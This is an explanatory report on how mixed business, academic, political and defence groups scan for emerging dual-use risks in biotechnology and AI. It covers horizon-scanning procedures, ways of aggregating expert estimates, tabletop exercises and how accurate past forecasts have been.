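# Cross-sector bodies for spotting emerging dual-use risks in biotechnology and AI

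## What is a cross-sectoral body for emerging security risks?

A cross-sectoral body is a standing or temporary group whose members come from at least two of four sectors: business, academia, politics and defence. Governments, scientific societies, companies and international organisations have set up such groups to look for new security risks in biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). Some are advisory boards that meet a few times a year, some are commissions that publish a report and disband, and others are public institutes that run their own tests on AI models. They mix sectors because the evidence about a new danger may be split between a company's order book, an unpublished experiment and a classified file, while the power to act on it usually lies with someone else.

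### Basic terms

Research or technology is dual-use when it has beneficial uses but people can also misuse it to cause serious harm. Synthetic DNA is a standard example. Manufacturers make it to a customer's specification and laboratories use it to develop drugs and vaccines, but it could also help someone engineer a pathogen. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a page from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes the technology as fundamental to American biotechnology and open to both unintentional and deliberate misuse.

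Software can be dual-use too. *A Critical Juncture* (Vestergaard, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used a generative AI tool for drug discovery to find toxic molecules instead. In under six hours, it identified 40,000, including nerve agents. The tool produced only a list, and making any of the substances would have required ingredients, equipment and skill.

Biosafety means preventing accidents with biological material, for example by using a ventilated cabinet to keep a flu sample away from a technician's face. Biosecurity means preventing theft or deliberate misuse of that material, for example by locking the freezer. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that assessments of AI-related biological risk have concentrated on deliberate misuse and given too little weight to accidents. Laboratory accidents are frequent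 but usually less severe than deliberate misuse, and AI may bring in hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories with no safety staff.

Synthesis screening is the check that makers of DNA and RNA run on each order and the customer placing it. If a university orders the gene for a fluorescent jellyfish protein, the supplier compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, finds no match and ships the order. A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological systems. A detergent maker might use one to design an enzyme that works in cold water. The Joint Research Centre's *Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's science service, draws on a dataset of 480 such models.

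Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later but that few people yet recognise. These signs, called weak signals, are ambiguous hints of change, such as a single preprint (a paper posted before peer review) or a product launch. For example, if a start-up begins selling a cheap kit for reading the DNA in garden soil, amateurs may soon do work that once needed a laboratory, or the kit may not sell. The UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) describes weak signals as early signs that people judge significant by intuition. *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020), a study by the US National Academies, likewise acknowledges that scanning happens before there is firm evidence and relies on scanners' instincts.

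### What each sector knows and what it may overlook

Companies know much more than outsiders about their unreleased products and their customers. A DNA supplier can see who ordered which sequence yesterday, and an AI developer can see how a model performed in biological tests before the public hears of it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points to limited visibility into how AI providers monitor, escalate and respond to biological findings, even under that law.

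Competition gives companies a reason not to look closely for risks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that responsible DNA suppliers in the United States have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. Yet major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market, presumably because careful firms are no longer at a disadvantage when every firm has the same duty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes screening's political momentum partly to industry support, but also lists regulatory capture as a risk, since firms may bend the rules to suit themselves. A company representative on a cross-sectoral body therefore contributes information but also has a commercial interest.

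Academics hear of results early, at conferences, in seminars and while reviewing one another's papers. They can also tell a real advance from an exaggerated one. But according to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential. They also have a reason to stay quiet, because raising an alarm about a line of research may put their own grants and publications at risk.

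Defence and intelligence agencies know about intentions. A biologist can explain that a method might yield a toxin, but an agency with sources abroad may know whether anybody is trying to make one. The agency is likely to overlook risks from its own side's work. In 2017, a transatlantic group of experts scanning biological engineering listed accelerated research by defence agencies as a development to watch, and the National Academies record that new programmes of this kind led biosecurity specialists to debate whether such research was desirable. An agency is badly placed to raise that question about its own work, and secrecy makes the problem worse because outside colleagues cannot correct an assessment they never see.

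Politicians know what a legislature will pass and what a treasury will fund, knowledge that specialists tend to underrate. Screening has support from both American parties and from industry, yet Hopkins finds that congressional gridlock and limits of jurisdiction still obstruct it. Politicians also have reason to neglect problems that will arise only after the next election. The UK government's working definition of horizon scanning, in the Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025), deliberately places the search "beyond the Parliamentary term". Political attention also comes and goes. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, the Trump administration was reviving biosecurity efforts in 2026, years after cutting the departments concerned.

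Some evidence suggests that mixed groups make better judgements. Specialists in horizon scanning told the National Academies that an expert's judgement declines dramatically outside a narrow field, that groups consistently estimate better than individuals, and that diverse groups tend to be more accurate. Age, years of experience and number of publications do not explain who predicts well. However, these findings concern judgement in general and do not establish that a military officer, a chief executive and a virologist would outperform three virologists. Members of a mixed group also bring their sectors' motives for staying silent along with their knowledge.

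### From signal to action

Getting from the first hint of a risk to protection against it takes five stages: signal, assessment, warning, decision and action. The benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA in the buyer's laboratory, illustrates each sector's role in these stages.

The earliest signal is in the manufacturer's development plans, and academics may pick up the next one from a preprint or a product demonstration. To assess these signals, biologists and engineers can test the length and accuracy of the DNA strands the machine makes, while intelligence analysts can judge whether anyone hostile wants such a machine.

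Someone must then turn the assessment into a warning by telling a person with the power to act what may happen, how soon, and what would help. People can easily assume this has been done when it has not. Meyer and Otto (2016), who study warnings about war and mass atrocity, argue in *How to warn* for a clearer distinction between signs of trouble and actual warnings. For example, a worrying paragraph in a technical paper is a sign, and it becomes a warning when someone addresses it to a minister, an agency head or a company board.

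The decision belongs mainly to politicians and senior officials, who weigh the warning against other demands on money and time. Companies are involved again when the decision is carried out, along with laboratories and the police. In the American case, the White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative explains that, under this policy, recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify their customers and report flagged orders. Benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A good part of the risk can remain uncovered even at this last stage, because privately funded laboratories fall outside the policy, NIST's duties depend on available funds, and a later administration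 can revise the policy.

People who work on preventing armed conflict have spent longer than biosecurity specialists studying why warnings fail to lead to action. GSDRC's *Conflict early warning and early response*, a review from a research helpdesk, identifies the link between warning and preventive response as the biggest challenge. *Warning Without Response*, by Monnier, Benett and colleagues, gives several reasons for the gap. Decision-makers ask for more data and more certainty before they act, and current crises draw attention away from abstract risks. Mandates are ambiguous, and nobody has settled in advance what should trigger a response. Sometimes no one has the staff or equipment to act quickly.

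Meyer and Otto put more of the blame on the warning itself, and argue that the research literature overemphasises political will and treats warnings as unproblematic. If the main problem is unwilling listeners, a cross-sectoral body needs politicians among its members or a legal right to a reply, but if the problem is poor warnings, it needs people who can write specific, credible ones. Both problems may be present at once. Conflict is also an imperfect guide, because governments usually have more past cases to compare with unrest abroad than with a new laboratory technique.

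### Four jobs that people often confuse

Scanning for new risks is only one part of biosecurity. The people doing it do not know beforehand whether the next risk will come from a machine, a method or a change in who can afford either. The National Academies note that some scanning procedures end with collecting findings, while others also include discussing and rating them.

Policy advisers start with an issue that somebody has already identified and recommend what a government or company should do about it. A model from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, which the National Academies reproduce, separates this work from spotting new issues. The first phase is horizon scanning, which means identifying and monitoring developments. The second is assessing the challenges they pose for policy, and the third is working out desirable futures and the measures that might lead to them. A body can do the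 first phase well without taking part in the others.

Reviewing particular experiments or products is narrower than spotting emerging risks. Reviewers are given a proposal, a manuscript or an AI model and must say whether it may go ahead and on what conditions. They need technical detail and often a deadline. Even if they judge every case correctly, they can miss a danger that nobody submitted for review.

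Outbreak monitoring watches for disease that is already spreading, through hospital reports, laboratory samples and similar data. A body that scans for emerging risks might instead notice that benchtop synthesizers are getting cheaper. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) gives outbreak monitoring its own chapter, with COVID-19 as the stress test, and covers AI models, biological data and synthesis screening in a separate chapter on prevention.

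Confusing these jobs leads people to unfairly fault a disease-surveillance network for overlooking a new protein-design model. It also leaves gaps when people assume that someone is watching for such models because the network exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the US system is structurally incapable of detecting certain classes of threat.

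### How to tell whether such a body works

A body's foresight should be judged separately from the response to its warnings, because the body may spot a risk in time and be ignored, or persuade a government to act on a mistake. *Early Warning and Early Response*, from GPPAC, a network of peacebuilding organisations, made this distinction for conflict warning and found the value of early warning unproven in both respects. Forecasters had made inaccurate predictions or missed important events, and responses were too weakly linked to the warnings.

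Four measures bear on foresight. A correct warning is one that later events bear out. A miss is a serious risk that emerged without a warning from a body whose job covered it, and a false alarm is a warning of something that did not come about. Any body can avoid misses by warning about everything, so its false alarms have to count too. Lead time, the fourth measure, is the interval between the warning and the moment when the risk becomes widely known or does harm. It is long enough only if

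lead time > time to decide + time to carry out the decision.

The American screening policy appeared 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order, and it takes full effect in October 2027, more than two years after that deadline. With delays this long, even a correct warning could have been of little use if it came only one year ahead.

Response is mainly a matter of uptake, meaning whether a warning or recommendation changed a decision, budget, rule or practice. Such changes are hard to trace to one source. Hopkins attributes the momentum behind screening to national-security concern in both parties, industry support and several biosecurity incidents. Any adviser who called for screening can point to the new policy, but it is harder to show that the advice caused it.

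The greatest difficulty is that when a body warns of a danger, a government acts and the harm is prevented, the public record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

| | Harm followed | No harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| The body warned | Correct warning, but the response failed or came too late | False alarm, or a warning that worked |
| The body did not warn | Miss | No visible event |

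For this reason the National Academies reject the "hit rate" as a measure of horizon scanning. They suggest asking instead whether a scan led policy makers to consider more issues or more options. That is a fair test of a scan's usefulness in a meeting, but a low bar for a body meant to prevent serious harm. The Government Office for Science also finds the benefits of foresight work hard to prove, because they are often bad ideas avoided and assumptions quietly corrected, which are difficult to trace back to that work.

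Researchers can estimate what would have happened without a warning if they have enough past cases. Monnier and colleagues cite an estimate from an International Monetary Fund paper that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet experienced conflict. Such a figure depends on estimating wars that did not happen, but researchers have many armed conflicts to learn from, including more than 60 in 2024 alone. Biological weapons have rarely been used, so a comparable estimate for engineered pathogens would rest on far less data.

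Some warnings and safeguards can still be tested without waiting for a catastrophe. If a body warned that benchtop synthesizers would become cheap and capable, their price and performance will show whether it was right, whether or not anyone misuses one. Under the new American policy, NIST will red-team the screening systems by making authorised attempts to get dangerous orders past them. The share that gets through will show how much protection the policy provides.

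## How does a mixed group of experts scan for new risks?

Expert horizon scans tend to follow the same sequence. Organisers set the scope, choose the experts and ask them for candidate issues, short descriptions of developments that might matter later. The experts score the issues anonymously, discuss them and score them again, and the organisers publish the issues with the highest scores. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine experts' judgements. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, describes the aim as using knowledge distributed among many people. Ordinary meetings are often bad at this because a senior or confident speaker can settle a question before a quieter colleague mentions a fact that would have changed the decision.

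### Setting the scope

The organisers first decide which subject, region and period to cover and who will use the results. They also choose between exploratory and issue-centred scanning. Exploratory scanning means looking for the first signs of issues that nobody has identified yet. Issue-centred scanning means looking for further signs that confirm a known issue or fill in its details. A team can do both. It might explore by reading new preprints to see what turns up, then move to issue-centred scanning by listing benchtop synthesizers and recording their prices and the length of DNA they can print.

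Issue-centred scanning is easier to automate because the organisers know which words to search for. *Trouble on the horizon* (Hulme, 2024), a review of ways to anticipate invasive species, describes a European Food Safety Authority system that monitors over 12,000 sources in 72 languages for more than 1,000 plant pests. But such a list contains only threats that somebody already knows about. More than half of the alien species recorded since 1950 had not previously been recorded as established in another region, so a list of known invaders would have missed them.

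Even small changes to a scan's scope affect what it produces. In *Bioengineering Horizon Scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2024) describe an exploratory scan that ended with a workshop in October 2019. They asked participants for issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact", and told them not to submit whole topics such as gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property). They had also widened their definition of bioengineering since a similar scan in 2017. Two of the 20 issues they published would have fallen outside the old definition: neuron-like implants that could add new senses, and the governance of cognitive enhancement.

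### From 83 issues to 20

The bioengineering scan illustrates the remaining steps well because its organisers published the method in detail. A panel of six recruited 38 participants from six continents, about half of whom had not taken part in 2017. Twenty-three came from the natural sciences and 15 from the social sciences and humanities. The organisers acknowledge that industry, policy-makers and communities were under-represented, so the group was much more varied in discipline and geography than in sector.

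Each participant submitted two to five issues. After the organisers merged duplicates, 83 issues remained, and participants had about three weeks to score them privately from 0 to 1,000. Each score had to reflect plausibility, novelty and impact together, and no participant could give two issues the same score. Participants also noted whether they had heard of each issue before.

People use scales differently. If one expert's scores run from 700 to 900 and another's from 0 to 1,000, the second expert will have far more influence on a ranking by simple averages. The organisers therefore converted the scores to z-scores:

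z = (score − the participant's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the participant's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores are spread, so dividing by it makes scores from people who use a narrow range comparable with scores from people who use a wide one. The 41 issues with the highest average z-scores went forward to the workshop.

The organisers considered asking for separate scores for plausibility, novelty and impact, but thought the benefit would be too small to justify the extra work for participants. They also decided not to ask how uncertain people were, because they believed experts are poor at estimating their own uncertainty. These choices kept the exercise manageable and comparable with the 2017 scan. But a combined score cannot distinguish an unlikely but catastrophic risk from a likely but minor one, and that difference would matter to a security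 official.

Before the workshop, at least two participants researched each issue as "cynics", so that its proposer would not be the only one who knew the subject. Twenty-five people then met in Cambridge and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. The proposer had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken. Everyone then scored the issue again, anonymously. The workshop was less geographically diverse than planned because the participants from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia could not attend.

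The organisers grouped the top 20 issues they published by when they were likely to become relevant (within five years, in five to ten years, or later), but didn't rank them, to avoid a false sense of precision. The first group included "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers and may not ask why a customer wants them. It also included advances in protein design, which could yield new medicines or more lethal toxins. The malicious use of drugs that act on the brain was in the last group. Many of the other issues, such as crops for a changing climate and replacement organs from pigs, had little to do with security.

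Hulme criticises horizon scans in invasion biology for often listing issues that researchers already know well. One reason is that academic journals expect published evidence for each issue, and the newest signals have little or none. In the bioengineering scan, too, an average of 70 per cent of participants had already heard of each issue. Its list is still useful, because a minister may never have heard of something that most bioengineers know. But the result suggests that scans of this kind are better at informing people outside a field than at discovering what its specialists have missed.

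To get more unusual proposals, the organisers secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates and submit speculative issues with large potential effects. They also secretly asked two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. The first pair submitted nine proposals, of which six reached the shortlist and four reached the final 20. Two ordinary participants would have been expected to supply about one of the final 20. These results are encouraging, but they come from very few people, who may simply have been good at writing proposals. Their issues were also only slightly less familiar than the rest, and 68 per cent of participants had heard of them.

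### Delphi and IDEA

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A panel of experts answers questions, and a facilitator sends round an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Anyone with an extreme answer has to justify it. The experts then revise their answers over one or more further rounds, in the hope that they will converge on a better judgement.

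The bioengineering scan used a newer variant called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Participants research the question and usually make a first private estimate. They then discuss their differences directly and make a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines the results mathematically. Participants do not have to agree, because the discussion is meant to share information and make sure everyone interprets the question the same way.

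Whether Delphi or IDEA suits a cross-sector body better depends partly on its members. In a Delphi exercise, a junior official can contradict a general anonymously. In an IDEA workshop, people can question each other and clear up misunderstandings quickly, although rank may influence what they say aloud. Defence officials pose a particular problem for Delphi, because those whose reasons are classified may be unable to justify an extreme answer and may move towards the average. IDEA lets them keep their estimates, but the others still cannot check the reasons for them.

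Critics object that Delphi can give people unjustified confidence in subjective opinions. Kemp and colleagues accept that the method has limits but argue that asking experts is warranted where data are lacking, and that structured methods improve group judgement. Even if the procedure is sensible, how often its judgements have proved right is a separate question.

### What happens to the dissenter

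Whether a group issues a warning can depend on the formula it uses to combine its experts' estimates. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that, within three years, a company will openly sell a benchtop synthesizer with no built-in screening. Their answers are 2, 5, 10, 10 and 40 per cent. The expert who answered 40 works for a parts supplier and has seen some unusual orders.

The mean is the sum divided by the number of experts:

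(2 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 40) ÷ 5 = 13.4 per cent

The median is the middle answer, 10 per cent. To find the geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), so 40 per cent becomes 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.667. The fifth root of the product of the five odds is about 0.098, which converts back to a probability of 0.098 ÷ 1.098, or about 8.9 per cent.

| Method | All five experts | Without the dissenter | If the dissenter had said 80 |
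|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.4% | 6.8% | 21.4% |
| Median | 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.9% | 5.7% | 12.3% |

The dissenter's estimate accounts for 8 of the 13.4 percentage points in the mean. The median would be the same whether that person said 11 per cent or 99. The geometric mean of odds gives a high estimate some weight, but less than the mean does. It is much more sensitive than the mean to very low estimates. If the most sceptical expert had said 0.1 per cent instead of 2, the result would have dropped from 8.9 to 5.1 per cent, while the mean would hardly have changed. A single estimate of zero would make the result zero.

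A ministry that had promised to act on any risk above 12 per cent would act if given the mean but not if given either of the other two figures, even though all three come from the same expert opinions. No formula can show whether the dissenter is badly mistaken or the only one with the relevant information. A body that hopes to benefit from mixing sectors should therefore report the spread of estimates alongside the combined figure and find out why the dissenter disagrees.

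A similar problem arises when experts score likelihood and impact separately. Hulme points out that the ranking of risks can change depending on whether assessors add the two scores or multiply them. On a scale of 1 to 5, a rare but severe risk with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5 ties with a risk that scores 3 on both if assessors add the scores (6 each), but ranks below it if they multiply them (5 against 9). Hulme notes a general preference for multiplication but recommends plotting likelihood and impact on a chart instead, so that decision-makers can see both.

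### The 80 questions exercise

Another group at Cambridge used a different procedure to draw up a research agenda for the British government's 2018 biological security strategy. The group sought unanswered questions whose answers would help policy-makers (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021, *80 questions for UK biological security*). The exercise covered natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks, including threats to animals, plants and the environment as well as to people.

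A panel of six experts chose the topics and invited 59 people in April 2019, of whom 41 joined. They included one business representative and one parliamentarian, and the rest came from 12 universities, five government agencies and five other institutes. The government agencies included the Foreign and Commonwealth Office and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, so all four sectors had some representation. But academics greatly outnumbered participants from business and Parliament, and one business representative could hardly know what DNA suppliers, drug companies and makers of laboratory equipment were each seeing.

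Each participant was to consult colleagues and then submit 5 to 25 questions. The consultations brought in another 168 experts, 60 of whom contributed questions directly. Each question had to be answerable through realistic research and have a factual answer that did not depend on value judgements. After merging overlapping questions, the organisers had 450 in six categories.

In the vote that followed, participants picked the top 10 per cent of questions in any category they knew enough about. Of the 32 people who voted, seven voted in only one category and eight in all six, so generalists influenced more of the list than specialists did.

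Thirty-five participants attended a one-day workshop on 17 July 2019. Small groups first cut and reworded the questions, then sorted them into gold, silver and bronze. The facilitators, who came from the panel that had chosen the participants, sought consensus on each question. By the final session there were 80 gold, 47 silver and 46 bronze questions. The full group then replaced 11 of the gold questions with eight silver and three bronze ones, using a majority vote where necessary.

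The final list has six questions on bioengineering and 13 on preventing misuse. The other 61 concern disease, invasive species, governance, and communication and behaviour. The questions include whether advances in custom DNA synthesis threaten the UK and how to reduce the danger, and how a non-state group would most plausibly create a biological threat. Some seem to come close to breaking the rule against value judgements. For example, research alone probably could not settle which principles should balance the benefits of research against the duty to prevent weapons.

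Kemp and colleagues admit several limits. The results depended on whom the panel invited and whom those people knew, and no participant specialised in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance. Participants in such exercises often prefer general questions to specific ones, although the facilitators tried to correct for this. The organisers did not use a particular theory of risk to frame the questions.

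The procedure had no specific step for finding neglected questions with unusually large consequences, which is its most serious limitation for a body that watches for emerging dangers. Low-probability, high-impact events are hard to find by voting because most voters will not have heard of them or will think them far-fetched. Consensus and majority voting make this worse by filtering out concerns that only one person holds. The organisers suggest using devil's advocates in future, as the bioengineering scan did at its workshop three months later, which involved several of the same people.

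The bioengineering scan identified developments to watch, with rough dates, while the other exercise produced 80 questions to guide research funding. Neither specifies what a particular official should do or by when, so someone would still have to turn the results into a warning.

*JRC horizon scanning on dual-use civil and military research* (2020), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had another purpose. It counts research as dual-use if defence organisations can use civilian results, or the reverse. By that definition, a better wound dressing developed in a hospital and adopted by an army is dual-use even though it harms nobody. The scanners identified 14 issues and discussed seven in more detail. They considered six of the seven highly relevant within about ten years and the other a longer-term prospect. Four of the seven were wholly or partly biological: multifunctional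 materials, gene editing, human enhancement and synthetic biology.

This definition can reveal military interest in biology that a scan run by academics might miss. It is less suited to finding ways a lone attacker could misuse a commercial product that no army wants. A WHO scan was closer to this second concern, and identified 15 priorities among scientific developments that could cause concern over two decades. Anyone comparing lists of "dual-use" issues therefore needs to check which meaning the organisers used.

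### Current practice

Governments and international organisations now run many technology scans. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by organisations ranging from government units to international initiatives. Fraunhofer ISI, a German innovation research institute that contributed to the OECD review, reports in *Scan of scans* that it synthesised 64 recent, openly available scans.

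The OECD finds that practice varies widely, that early signals are still hard to interpret, and that robust standards and international collaboration are needed. The key technologies it identifies include bioengineering, quantum technologies and advanced materials. The lack of common standards matters when governments want to combine results. If one country's experts score novelty and another's score impact, a biological risk that appears on both lists is less well confirmed than it seems, and even less so if the same well-connected specialists took part in both scans.

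A common standard could also do harm if it made every scan follow the same procedure, because they would then tend to miss the same things. It would be safer to let organisers choose their own method and standardise what they report, including who took part, how participants scored the issues and how much they disagreed.

### What tabletop exercises add

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis. In May 2018, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held the *Clade X exercise*, a day of simulated National Security Council meetings about a severe pandemic. Prominent figures in national security and epidemic response played ten US government leaders. The designers mixed elements of real events with researched fiction so that the players would face some of the difficult decisions national leaders might have to make.

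RAND has since run exercises on AI and biology. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a global pandemic, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons.

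The participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them fundamentally. Someone who sees AI as a modest aid to attackers, for example, might reasonably leave the models alone and fund intelligence work instead. The recommendations also depended on whether participants preferred to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, what they thought would justify escalation against another state, and how much scientific and commercial progress they would give up for security.

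A horizon scan can list AI-designed viruses as a risk, but it may never reveal that two officials who both voted for the issue would respond to it in opposite ways. Exercises expose such disagreements before a real crisis and show what information decision-makers would want but not have. RAND's participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. Other proposals included monitoring the spread of weapons and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence.

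These findings are not evidence that the scenario is likely, because the designers chose the threat in advance and the players could not discover a different one. Participants may have emphasized early warning partly because the virus in the scenario had already escaped. A scenario about a company deciding whether to release a risky AI model might have led them to put safety testing first. Exercises are therefore most useful after a scan, when a government has a shortlist of risks and wants to know whether it could respond to them.

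### What AI does in a scan

Most of the 167 practitioners surveyed for the OECD and World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight*, who work in government, business, academia and civil society, already use AI to look for signals and analyse large amounts of data. According to the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future of thinking* (2025), between 60 and 69 per cent use it for tasks such as synthesising data, scanning and grouping related signals. They regard it as a research assistant that gathers and summarises well but lacks true judgement. Fewer use it to generate ideas or challenge their own.

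*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI can help at each stage of scanning, from finding sources to extracting and translating the relevant text, removing duplicates and presenting the results in a readable form. In 2018, a British public health team spent half of each day searching nearly a hundred online sources for rumours of disease. The UK Health Security Agency has since experimented with language models that process news in over 100 languages. The models identify repeated reports of the same event and summarise the disease or symptom, place and time in each report.

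Hulme finds that automated systems can be poor at detecting weak signals because they produce so much noise, and that two Australian-linked biosecurity systems became obsolete because of high costs and low success rates. Suppose software reads 100,000 reports a month and ten of them concern a real new risk. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, analysts will receive about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. Better models can reduce the error rate, but they cannot find a signal that exists only in private company records or classified files.

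Miles and colleagues also tried using AI in place of a panel, asking Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to estimate how 100 experts would vote on the likely cause of a future pandemic. Copilot gave bacteria many more votes than a real panel of Brazilian experts did, as the real panel overwhelmingly expected a virus. The researchers suggest that experts could discuss the difference as a guard against groupthink, but do not treat the invented votes as data. Using the votes only to prompt discussion seems right, because they all come from one model and so are not independent opinions. The comparison dates from June 2023, so it is a poor guide to how well today's models would judge the same question.

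People would still have to make some choices even if a model had excellent judgement. Miles and colleagues consider human judgement central to setting a scan's framework, because this involves goals, priorities and conflicting interests. Someone has to decide whether a threat to crops deserves as much attention as a threat to people, whether a small chance of a catastrophe should come before a near-certain but limited harm, and who should see a finding that could help an attacker. In the example of the 100,000 reports, a stricter filter would spare analysts many false alarms but might discard one of the ten real signals. Where to set it depends on how bad a missed outbreak would be compared with the wasted work, and the analysts doing that work are usually not the people who would suffer the outbreak.

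## How often have horizon scans and expert forecasts been right?

Few people have checked whether old horizon scans and technology forecasts came true. Those who have checked technology forecasts report success rates that vary from 14 to 89 per cent, largely because they defined success differently.

### How to score a scan

Suppose a panel publishes a list of 20 issues. Ten years later, 8 of them have turned out to matter, and so have 4 important developments that the panel left out. This gives two scores:

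share of the list that mattered = 8 ÷ 20 = 40 per cent

share of what mattered that was on the list = 8 ÷ (8 + 4) = 67 per cent

Statisticians call these precision and recall. False alarms lower precision, and misses lower recall. A panel can often raise one by letting the other fall. If this panel had published 40 issues and so caught 2 of the 4 it missed, its recall would have risen to 83 per cent (10 of 12), but its precision would have fallen to 25 per cent (10 of 40). A minister with only an hour might prefer the short list, while an office with enough staff to watch every issue might prefer the long one.

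Whether 40 per cent is a good result depends on how well an easier method would have done. Suppose the panel chose its 20 issues from 80 proposals, and all 12 of the important developments were among them. Choosing 20 proposals at random would have caught 3 on average, so the panel's 8 would show skill. The 4 misses would be a fault in the voting, since all 4 had been proposed. If nobody had proposed them, the fault would lie in the choice of participants.

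Forecasts with probabilities allow a finer test. A common one is the Brier score:

(probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50 per cent always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 did worse than someone who gave that answer every time.

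### Why most scans cannot be scored

Many scans are too vague to check. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, looked for predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020 and had to discard statements such as "growing role of information". They also left out whole publications that gave no clear date or few technical details. Even specific forecasts take a lot of work to check. In an American defence study from 2012, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, but verified only 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

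Horizon scans are usually harder to score than these forecasts because they list topics, such as "advances in protein design", rather than predictions. The 2019 bioengineering scan at least sorted its 20 issues by when they might become relevant, but its last group, for issues more than ten years away, has no end date, so those issues can never be proved wrong. The scan's combined scores also can't be converted back into probabilities. Checking whether the panel chose better than chance would require the 60 or so issues that dropped out as well as the final 20.

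The organisers of an annual conservation scan report in *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), an Applied Ecologists blog post, that their most successful issues over ten years were often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Vague issues were more likely to be familiar already and harder to respond to.

A government choosing between two methods, or two panels, needs to know which one has been right more often. The National Academies, however, reject hit rates for horizon scans, and had already argued in *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. Others think the consensus that experts reach while forecasting may be more valuable than the forecast.

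### A conservation list after ten years

The closest thing to a full audit of a horizon scan comes from conservation. In 2009, a group of specialists listed 15 little-known issues that might greatly affect the world's biodiversity. Sutherland and colleagues checked the list a decade later in *Ten Years On*, using scientific literature and news coverage. They judged that five issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had a low effect, and three had not emerged.

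Precision is therefore 33 per cent if only the widespread effects count and 73 per cent if the moderate ones do too. Either figure is respectable for issues that were meant to be obscure. However, the scanners assessed their own work, and published attention is an imperfect measure of importance. The review's headline counts cover only issues on the list, so they do not measure recall, the share of important issues that the scan caught.

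Sutherland and colleagues also looked at 12 conservation organisations and found that they had become more aware of most of the issues, and more involved in them, since 2009. This is some evidence that the organisations took up the scan's findings, but they might have learned about issues such as microplastics from the newspapers anyway.

The result is partly relevant to dual-use risk, because it shows that a panel of specialists can pick out issues that become important ten years later. It gives less reason to expect that a panel could foresee deliberate misuse. Anyone can count plastic particles and publish the results, but a group trying to make a toxin will conceal its work, so even ten years later the scorers may not know whether a warning was right.

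### Military and civilian technology

Kott and Perconti, the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached the most optimistic result. They collected 81 forecasts from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an army project and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (not true) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as true if, anywhere in the world, the technology was on sale, was in use (even experimentally), or had passed tests as a complete system.

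The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. The success rate is 81 per cent if every forecast that was at least half right counts, and 89 per cent if pointing to a promising line of research is enough. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies*, repeat the figure of "76% or better" and recommend that NATO use such forecasts to plan research.

This assessment warrants caution because the assessors worked for the army and made their judgements by 2018, before the target year. They also rewrote forecasts of the form "possible, if research succeeds" as plain assertions that the technology would exist. Some forecasts contradicted each other, so an army planner reading them in 2000 would still have had to decide which to believe. For example, one author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform.

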